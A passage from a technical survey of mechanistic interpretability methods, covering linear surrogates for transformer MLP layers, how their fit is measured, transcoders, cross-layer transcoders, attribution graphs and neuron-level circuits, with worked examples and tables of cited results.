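3. On new text, calculate how much of the variation in $y$ the surrogate explains.
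4. Run the model with the surrogate in place of the layer, and measure how much worse it predicts new text.

Step 2 is a ridge regression. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the recorded inputs and outputs minus their averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, the solution is

$$W = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - W\bar x,$$

where the small number $\lambda$ penalizes large weights and keeps the calculation stable. The score in step 3 is the explained variance,

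$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - (Wx_i + b)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average output. For step 4, researchers usually report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 30 tokens. A 1% rise in perplexity is about 0.01 nats of extra loss.

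The score depends on the data as well as the weights. Take the neuron ReLU$(x-1)$ again. On the inputs 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, it outputs 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best straight line is $0.5x - 0.2$, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. On the inputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the line $x - 1$ would fit perfectly. In practice, the choice of text may not matter much. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted surrogates to all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, and repeated the fits on Wikipedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. Within each model, the layers' scores on the other two texts correlated with their Wikipedia scores at 0.95 to 0.99.

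For normally distributed inputs, one can calculate the surrogate from the layer's weights and the inputs' mean and covariance, without fitting anything. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the formulas, from which it follows that

$$W = W_2\,\text{diag}(\bar s)\,W_1,$$

where $\bar s$ holds the average slope of each neuron's activation function. For a ReLU, that is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. Unlike Oh and Schuler's tangent lines, a surrogate uses the average slope everywhere, so it is usually inexact but is the same matrix for every input.

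Finding the surrogate by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, is risky because stopping too early can make a nearly linear layer look highly nonlinear. In layer 1 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), Whipp's linear map had an $R^2$ of about 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while the exact solution scored 0.95. Training converges slowly because one entry of the layer's output varies about 100 times as much as the typical entry, and the inputs are also very uneven.

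### Why explained variance and perplexity can disagree

$R^2$ gives the most weight to the output entries that vary most. Suppose a layer's output has two entries with variances of 100 and 1. A surrogate that predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all has an $R^2$ of 100/101, or about 0.99. If later layers depend mainly on the second entry, replacing the layer with the surrogate could still ruin the model's predictions. Whipp therefore also calculated $R^2$ separately for each entry and took the median.

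| Layer | Overall $R^2$ | Median $R^2$ of single entries | Rise in perplexity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |

Neither score predicts how much perplexity rises when the surrogate replaces the layer. The surrogate for layer 1 of GPT-2 small gets most entries wrong but barely changes the model's perplexity of about 64. The surrogate for layer 0 of llama-160m fits better on both scores but nearly triples the model's perplexity from about 41. Whipp attributes this to some models being very sensitive to small errors in their early layers. In support of this, adding a few products of inputs to the llama surrogate cut the perplexity increase from 76 points to 43 while raising $R^2$ by only 0.002.

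Perplexity is the better measure of whether the model needs the nonlinearity. But it can also make a layer look linear when the layer does little, because then any replacement raises perplexity only slightly.

### Six models, layer by layer

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time with a linear surrogate and measured how much perplexity rose. Balogh tested six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters and fitted each surrogate by ridge regression on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

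| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | +0.4% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
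| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

Many layers can be replaced with little harm to performance, especially in the middle of the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one layer from 7 to 15 worsens performance by less than 4%. The table shows no middle layer below 4% in Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B, which contradicts Balogh's claim that every model has some, although untested layers in those models might fall below 4%.

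Some of the measured performance losses may be too high because the sample is small. Pythia-2.8B's layers have 2,560 inputs, so the regression estimates 2,561 numbers for each output entry from 10,000 tokens. By the standard formula for least squares, overfitting alone would add about a third to the surrogate's error on new text.

Balogh suggests that GPT-2 is easier to linearize because its MLP layers run after attention, whereas in Pythia both run in parallel on the same input. Nobody has tested this by training two models that differ only in that respect. Whipp's results count somewhat against it, since llama-160m also runs attention first, yet replacing some of its MLP layers with linear maps greatly degrades the model. The activation function doesn't explain the difference. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both use GeLU and have the same width and depth, but $R^2$ in layer 1 is 0.95 in GPT-2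 small and 0.45 in Pythia-160M. Whipp concludes that a layer's linearity depends on what it learned in training.

### Choosing between the surrogate and the layer at each position

Balogh trained gates that select either the layer or its surrogate at each position. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input, with one weight per entry and a constant. To train it, Balogh calculated $\delta$, the rise in loss at a position when the surrogate replaces the layer, and usually labeled the half of positions with the lowest $\delta$ as safe for the surrogate. In GPT-2, such gates sent 25 to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

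The gates did this even though they were poor at telling which positions were safe, scoring between 0.54 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most mistakes have almost no effect, so a gate only has to avoid enough of the positions where a mistake does serious harm. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was 0.003, but at one position in twenty it was 0.45 or more, which reduces the probability of the correct token by at least 36%.

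In 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, gating slightly lowered perplexity. Balogh takes this as a sign that the MLP layers overfit. But the improvement was never more than 0.1%, and each figure is for the best of four gate designs, so selection could account for some of it.

In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, most tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of texts did not in another, so an analyst can't rely on a fixed list of such tokens. The gates had at first seemed to separate function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. To test whether certain tokens always need the nonlinearity, Balogh listed 221 tokens with a high average $\delta$ and looked them up in other texts. In different Wikipedia articles, 149 of them occurred often enough to check. Only 47 still had a high average, and for 40 the surrogate did better than the original layer. The correlation between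 the tokens' averages in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and with a collection of fiction it was −0.06.

These correlations probably understate how stable the tokens are, since some averages came from as few as ten occurrences of a very uneven quantity. But in a second test, thirteen properties of a token, including its frequency and part of speech, also explained little of the variation in $\delta$, at most 1.3%. Balogh concludes that context determines where the nonlinearity matters, but the direct evidence for that is weaker. In the last layer, a gate given only what earlier layers had added to the token's embedding scored 0.605, compared with 0.567 for one given only the embedding. In layer 12, the scores were 0.575 and 0.568, so neither input was very informative.

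### Whether removing nonlinearity can improve a model

Balogh claims that some of GPT-2 Medium's MLP layers are "actively harmful". As evidence, Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 with fixed surrogates and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The replacement raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09 before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps, perplexity was 20.64, which is 10.2% lower than the original model's. This improvement is easier to interpret alongside the results for the other versions Balogh trained.

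| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity from the original |
|---|---|
| Four linear layers, no fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear layers, fine-tuned | −10.2% |
| Four linear layers, fine-tuned for longer | −13.5% |
| All layers left as they were, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Four layers with gates, fine-tuned | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped more than fine-tuning with linear layers, so the linear layers made the result worse. Any version of GPT-2 given some training on Wikipedia will improve, because the original had not been trained on it. On fiction, the model with four linear layers had a perplexity 38.6% higher than the original's.

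Whipp ran a similar control on single layers of GPT-2 small, fine-tuning either the surrogate or the original layer for 200 steps and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In layer 1, perplexity fell by 6.9 points with the surrogate and by 20.7 with the original layer. In layer 10, it rose by 2.0 points with the surrogate and fell by 20.4 with the original.

Only the gated version beat ordinary fine-tuning. Its gates mix the two outputs at each position instead of choosing one, and on average they give the surrogate 64% of the weight. Balogh trained the gates for 3,000 further steps with everything else fixed, and reports that the ordinary fine-tuning had the same total compute budget. But the gated model keeps all four MLP layers and adds a linear path beside each, so it can do things the ordinary model cannot. Its better result suggests that adding a linear path helps, but doesn't show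 that the nonlinear computation was harmful. The experiment also covers only one model, evaluated mainly on the kind of text it was fine-tuned on.

### The residual connection makes layers look linear

Linear maps fitted to transformers before these measurements gave results that seem to conflict. Mickus and colleagues fitted one to each MLP layer of BERT, using almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings. The maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, and they concluded that BERT makes real use of its activation functions. Two years later, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported that the step from one layer to the next is almost perfectly linear in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, with a score of 0.99.

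The main difference is in what the two groups measured. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared the whole residual stream before and after a complete transformer layer. They centered both sets of vectors, scaled each to a total length of 1, and calculated

$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2,$$

which is the $R^2$ of the best linear map. Because the update that a layer adds to the stream is usually small, a linear map can get most of the way by copying its input.

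In this example, the stream has a single entry and the layer's update depends only on the size of that entry, not its sign.

| Stream before | Update | Stream after |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | +1 | −11 |
| −6 | −1 | −7 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 |
| 12 | +1 | 13 |

The best linear prediction of the stream after the layer is the stream before it. The squared errors add up to 4, out of a total of 364, so the linearity score is 0.99. The best linear prediction of the update is 0 for every input, so the update's linearity score is 0. The update has no linear part, but the layer looks 99% linear when the score is computed on the stream, because the residual connection carries the old value forward.

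Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge this. When they subtracted the old stream and scored only the update, linearity fell considerably, and the updates had small norms compared with the stream. Their scores for updates are still useful for comparisons. Fine-tuning raised these scores by 0.004 to 0.38 in all 28 combinations of model and task, so a model adapted to a narrow task may be somewhat easier to approximate than the original.

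### Larger models and several layers at once

Most experiments on larger models come from engineers who want to make them smaller or faster. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) calculates that replacing a standard MLP layer of width $d$ with its linear surrogate reduces the number of weights from about $8d^2$ to $d^2$, or by 87.5%.

Path expansion through a whole model would require replacing many layers at once, and the errors then compound. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases multiplied, replacing 12 of those layers would raise perplexity by at most 34%, but replacing 12 middle layers together raised it by 246%, and by 72% after some fine-tuning. Each surrogate was fitted to the inputs its layer receives in the intact model, and those inputs change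 once earlier layers are also replaced.

Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced up to half the layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have gated MLPs, without retraining. They replaced either the attention part alone or the whole layer, and compared the results with deleting layers. The intact Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scores an average of 70.2 on eight benchmarks, where guessing would score about 34.

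| What they replaced | With linear maps | With nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in 8 layers | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Attention in 12 layers | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| 4 complete layers | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| 8 complete layers | 59.3 | 40.2 |
| 12 complete layers | 50.4 | 43.9 |

Comparing linear replacement with deletion separates layers that are linear from layers that hardly matter. Eight of the attention layers seem to hardly matter on these tests. Their linear replacements use only the current position, so they can't move information between positions, and deleting the layers did no more harm than replacing them. Replacing complete layers with linear maps preserves much more performance than deleting them, but the model still loses 11 points when eight layers are replaced. Most of that loss probably comes from the MLPs, since replacing attention alone did little damage, although the two experiments may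 not have replaced the same layers.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replaced a run of consecutive layers with one linear map. In Llama 2 7B, removing a quarter of the model this way preserved 92.5% of its average benchmark score without retraining, though higher compression required retraining. This isn't strong evidence that the removed layers were linear, because the method picks the run of layers that changes the direction of the residual stream least and leaves most of the stream untouched. It therefore benefits from the same effect that produced the 0.99 linearity score. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 46.8% to 46.4%, while accuracy on a test of choosing the right Chinese idiom fell from 41.6% to 25.2%.

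None of these experiments isolates the gated MLP layers that most current models use. Such layers can be expected to be harder to fit, for a mathematical reason. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) points out that multiplying a ReLU gate by a second linear signal gives a piecewise quadratic function, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer is piecewise linear. Whipp added 16 products of inputs to each surrogate to test whether such products were what the linear fits had missed. The median gain in $R^2$ over 36 layers was below 0.01, and the largest, 0.13, was in Pythia-160M, which has no gates. This suggests that the surrogates miss something more complicated than a few products.

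Whipp also fitted two gated layers in TinyLlama-1.1B and found an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07. The median for single entries was below zero, meaning the surrogate did worse than guessing the average, which is a symptom of overfitting. With 2,048 inputs and at most about 24,000 tokens for the fit, overfitting could produce scores of around −0.1 even for a layer with no linear part. The true linear share of these layers could therefore be higher than measured. Measuring it reliably in a gated model with billions of parameters would take far more data and, ideally, a comparison with deletion.

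### Relations that one affine map decodes

A computation that spans many layers can be close to linear for one purpose even if the individual layers are not. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models recall facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They looked for a single affine map that, for every musician, turns the model's middle-layer vector for the musician's name into the final vector from which the model predicts the instrument.

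They estimated the map from eight example subjects. For each subject, they calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes to the subject's vector change the final vector. They averaged the eight matrices and the eight corresponding constants, then multiplied the averaged matrix by a fixed number above 1 because it tended to underestimate the size of changes. The resulting map predicted the model's answers better than one fitted by ordinary regression to the same eight examples.

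Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for a majority of subjects. For some others, every linear method they tried failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are people or companies, and the researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. Relations with few possible answers are also easier to get right by chance, so scores for different relations are not directly comparable.

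To check whether the model uses these directions, the researchers inverted the map to calculate what change to the vector for "Miles Davis" should produce "guitar". They then made the change and let the rest of the model run normally. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. The maps could also recover facts that a prompt had suppressed. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again, the model almost always repeated the error. On about 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct 2% of the time, while applying the map for the relevant relation to the subject's vector gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

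These results support a linear description of some relations from end to end, but they don't show how the layers in between compute them. Earlier layers have already added the information about the trumpet to the vector for "Miles Davis", and applying the same kind of map to the name's initial embedding worked much worse.

### Rare tokens and dense matrices

An average can hide a surrogate's failures on the tokens where the layer matters most. Suppose a surrogate is perfect on 99 tokens out of 100 and raises the loss on the last one by 3 nats. Perplexity rises by only 3%, but the probability of the right answer on that one token falls to a twentieth of what it was. If the layer's job is to handle an unusual construction or recall an obscure fact, the surrogate may have removed the computation the analyst wanted to study. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a few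 tokens had much larger errors than the rest, which would fit this pattern. They suggest that these tokens have a large influence on the model's behavior.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives a more specific example from the last layer of GPT-2 small. Seven neurons in this layer are on for most tokens, and an eighth is on for only 11%. The eighth is almost never on when all seven are, but it is on 95% of the time when none of them is, and the layer's output vector is then nearly three times as long. Deleting the whole MLP layer raised perplexity by 10.1% on tokens where all seven are on and by 43.3% on tokens where none is. The pattern is absent from an untrained copy of the model, and none of 1,000 random choices of eight neurons with similar activity showed it as strongly. The deletion experiment shows where the layer matters most, but it doesn't measure how much of that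 effect is nonlinear, because it removed the layer instead of linearizing it. For the tokens that a linear map fitted worst, smooth polynomial curves of up to the seventh degree explained little of what the map had missed, at most 26% in this layer and 6% in layer 9.

Even if a surrogate works on every token, the analyst still has to interpret its matrix, which for GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries, almost all nonzero. The surrogate also averages over the neurons, so it no longer shows which neurons respond to what.

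One way to interpret such a matrix is singular value decomposition, which splits it into a sum of simple maps, each reading one input direction and writing to one output direction. Belrose and Rigg did this for a small ReLU network that recognizes handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. Its surrogate uses only ten input directions. Removing four of them from the images brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to roughly chance, although people could still read the digits. This network clearly relied on its linear part. However, digit recognition is much easier than predicting text, and Belrose and Rigg say that their approach offers little when even the best quadratic fit is poor. For such layers, an analyst needs a replacement that keeps some nonlinearity but has parts that are easier to interpret, which transcoders are designed to provide.

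## Replacing an MLP layer with sparse features

An affine map is easy to trace through, but it often approximates an MLP layer poorly. A transcoder can approximate the layer more closely because it has its own activation function. Although this makes it nonlinear, a transcoder is easier to analyze than the MLP layer for two reasons. Only a small fraction of its many thousands of units are active on any one token, so the explanation can leave out the rest. And with attention patterns and normalization divisors frozen, each unit's pre-activation (the input to its activation function) is linear in the activations of earlier units.

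The neurons of an ordinary MLP layer also have the second property. The case for transcoders therefore depends on their units being sparser and easier to interpret than the model's own neurons, which recent results have made less certain.

### How a transcoder works

Other researchers had proposed transcoders before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to develop them into a method for tracing circuits. For a vector $x$ entering the MLP layer, a transcoder computes

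$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, determines when it activates. Its column of $W_{dec}$, the decoder vector, is what it adds to the residual stream. An MLP layer with ReLU neurons has the same form, but a transcoder is much wider and its training minimizes a different quantity:

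$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalizes differences from the original layer's output. The second penalizes feature activity, so training favors solutions with few active features. Raising $\lambda$ makes the features sparser but the match to the original output worse. A sparse autoencoder has a similar structure but reproduces its own input, so its features describe what the model represents at one point rather than what the MLP layer does to that representation.

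To check whether the features were interpretable, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature was. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### Weights that hold for every input

Suppose an earlier feature has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a feature in a later transcoder has encoder vector $e_j$. Leaving normalization aside, the earlier feature directly contributes

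$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the later one's pre-activation. The activation $z_i$ depends on the input, but the dot product is a virtual weight and holds for every input.

Autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed connection, because the signal between them passes through neurons whose slopes change with the input. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it would not show whether a feature for English surnames also does. With transcoders, an analyst can list every earlier feature that has a large dot product with the later one. When the same calculation was applied to token embeddings for one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

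As in the one-layer model of Turner, Wu and Batson, a large weight can still be irrelevant, for instance because the two features are never active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reduce this problem by combining each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ with the features' average activity on real text:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

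A weight of 5 between two features that are never active together becomes 0. After this correction, many more of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games made sense. But if one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are rarely active together, so the formula makes this inhibitory connection look unimportant.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder avoids such chains by letting each feature contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones. For the residual stream $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the imitated MLP output are

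$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active features. On a capital-city analogy, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

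The shorter paths can misrepresent the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer version leaves out part of the mechanism.

Replacing every MLP layer with these features gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer language model, using up to 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Separate transcoders matched the original less often. Still, a model that differs from the original on half of these prompts can't substitute for it. Its errors compound across layers,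 as those of affine surrogates do.

### An attribution graph for one prompt

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors by building a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model, and record its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoder features, and freeze the patterns and divisors at their recorded values.
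3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the features' imitation of it, as a constant.

The resulting model has the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. The constants guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

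An attribution graph shows the steps of this computation. Its nodes are the active features, the embedded tokens, the error constants and the likely output tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\, e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of feature $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ includes all paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not those through other features. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation.

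Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature has activation 2 at that word, and a head at the last position attends to the word with a frozen weight of 0.5. For simplicity, we assume that the head's OV circuit and the normalization leave vectors unchanged. A "Texas" feature at the last position has a threshold of 1. The "Dallas" decoder vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the "Texas" encoder vector and 0.4 with the unembedding vector of the token "Austin". The "Texas" decoder vector has a dot product of 2 with the "Austin" unembedding vector.

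| Edge | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Texas" to the logit of "Austin" | 1.5 × 2 | 3.0 |
| "Dallas" to the logit of "Austin" | 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.4 |

The "Texas" feature has a pre-activation of 1.5, which is above its threshold, so its activation is also 1.5. The logit is 3.4. If the activation of "Dallas" fell from 2 to 1, the pre-activation of "Texas" would drop to 0.75, the feature would turn off, and the logit would be only 0.2. A purely linear model would give 1.7, half the original logit. The edges describe the sums exactly on this prompt, but the description can fail for other activations because features can cross their thresholds.

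### Pruning the graph

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, including through indirect routes. To measure influence, they take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

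$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

In the Dallas example, 88% of the logit's input comes from "Texas" and 12% comes directly from "Dallas". All the input to "Texas" comes from "Dallas", so the total influence of "Dallas" is 100%, even though its direct edge to the logit is the smallest in the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behavior by 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable.

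The same calculation shows how much of the output the error constants account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that analysts can trace back to input tokens. In a sample graph, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders. Errors can dominate on unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error constants, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

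### Following an addition

Suppose a feature activates when its total input exceeds a threshold. It receives a separate contribution from each of two numbers and should activate exactly when they add up to 5. It must then activate for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 supply the same four contributions in different combinations, so if the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature would then wrongly activate for a sum of 4 or 6. A model therefore can't compute a general "sum is 5" feature from two numbers in one step.

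The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain the missing intermediate step. For 36 + 59, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 and activates features for a sum ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. However, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

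Attribution graphs don't explain the frozen attention patterns, which is why Kamath and colleagues added QK attributions. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where a model answers because something kept a "can't answer" feature from activating. Another problem is that features can be too narrow. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", no feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had even narrower features.

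### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also built replacement models from the original neurons, setting every neuron below a chosen activation to zero. These models did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on the measures they used for sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability. But a neuron's activation doesn't show how much the neuron matters for a particular output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output.

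They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". They kept a small set of units, fixed the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the gap between the two verbs' logits remained. Using neurons just after the activation function as the units, instead of entries of the MLP layer's output, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the earlier point that an activation function makes its own axes special. The circuits shrank further when the neurons were ranked by a form of relevance propagation, a gradient computed with attention patterns, divisors and parts of the activation functions frozen. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the gap, while the model has roughly 459,000 at each position. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

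Agreement in template sentences is a simple task, and the comparison was with autoencoders rather than transcoders. A second test was closer to how attribution graphs are used. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that earlier work had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoders. Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

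Neurons therefore support at least some of the same explanations as transcoders, without extra training or error constants. But a person still has to interpret hundreds of them, and selecting 23 based on their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a reason why the two approaches can agree. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The models they studied have gated MLP layers, so they first had to work out which input direction a gated neuron responds to. Its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{gate} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{up} \cdot x$. When the neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually large and positive, so $\sigma(g) \approx g$ and the activation is close to $gu$. Its gradient is then

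$$u\,w_{gate} + g\,w_{up},$$

which points along $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ when $u \approx g$ and along $w_{up} - w_{gate}$ when $u \approx -g$. A gated neuron therefore behaves like two units, one for each sign of its activation.

They defined a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Six of them show the range of results.

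| Model | Share of all features, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (less sparse version) | 11% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 12% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |

Neuron features are a small share of the features in most transcoders but a large share of the activations, because they activate more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski state that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers. But the averages they report over the later half of each model exceed 50% for 7 of the 13 transcoders, and range from 14 to 59% across all 13.

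These features also affect the models' behavior. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the matching transcoder features cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Whether the other features are real

If a feature reflects something in the original model, training a second transcoder from different random starting values should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B using TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million features, about 30 times as many, only 22,000 reappeared, including 10,500 neuron features. Many of the features that didn't reappear had barely moved from their random starting directions.

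But the result depends on the training method. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were reproducible without being copies of neurons. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU, so the instability of the TopK features is weak evidence against those transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the reproducible features represent.

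A second test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, which are similar if small changes to the input affect both in similar ways. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. It was about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features. In the later layers, the most active original neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder. Because this test used a JumpReLU transcoder, it raises doubts about the other features that the stability results don't settle. But the test covers only small changes, and a feature could still predict what happens when an analyst turns it off completely.

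### Reconstruction and prediction

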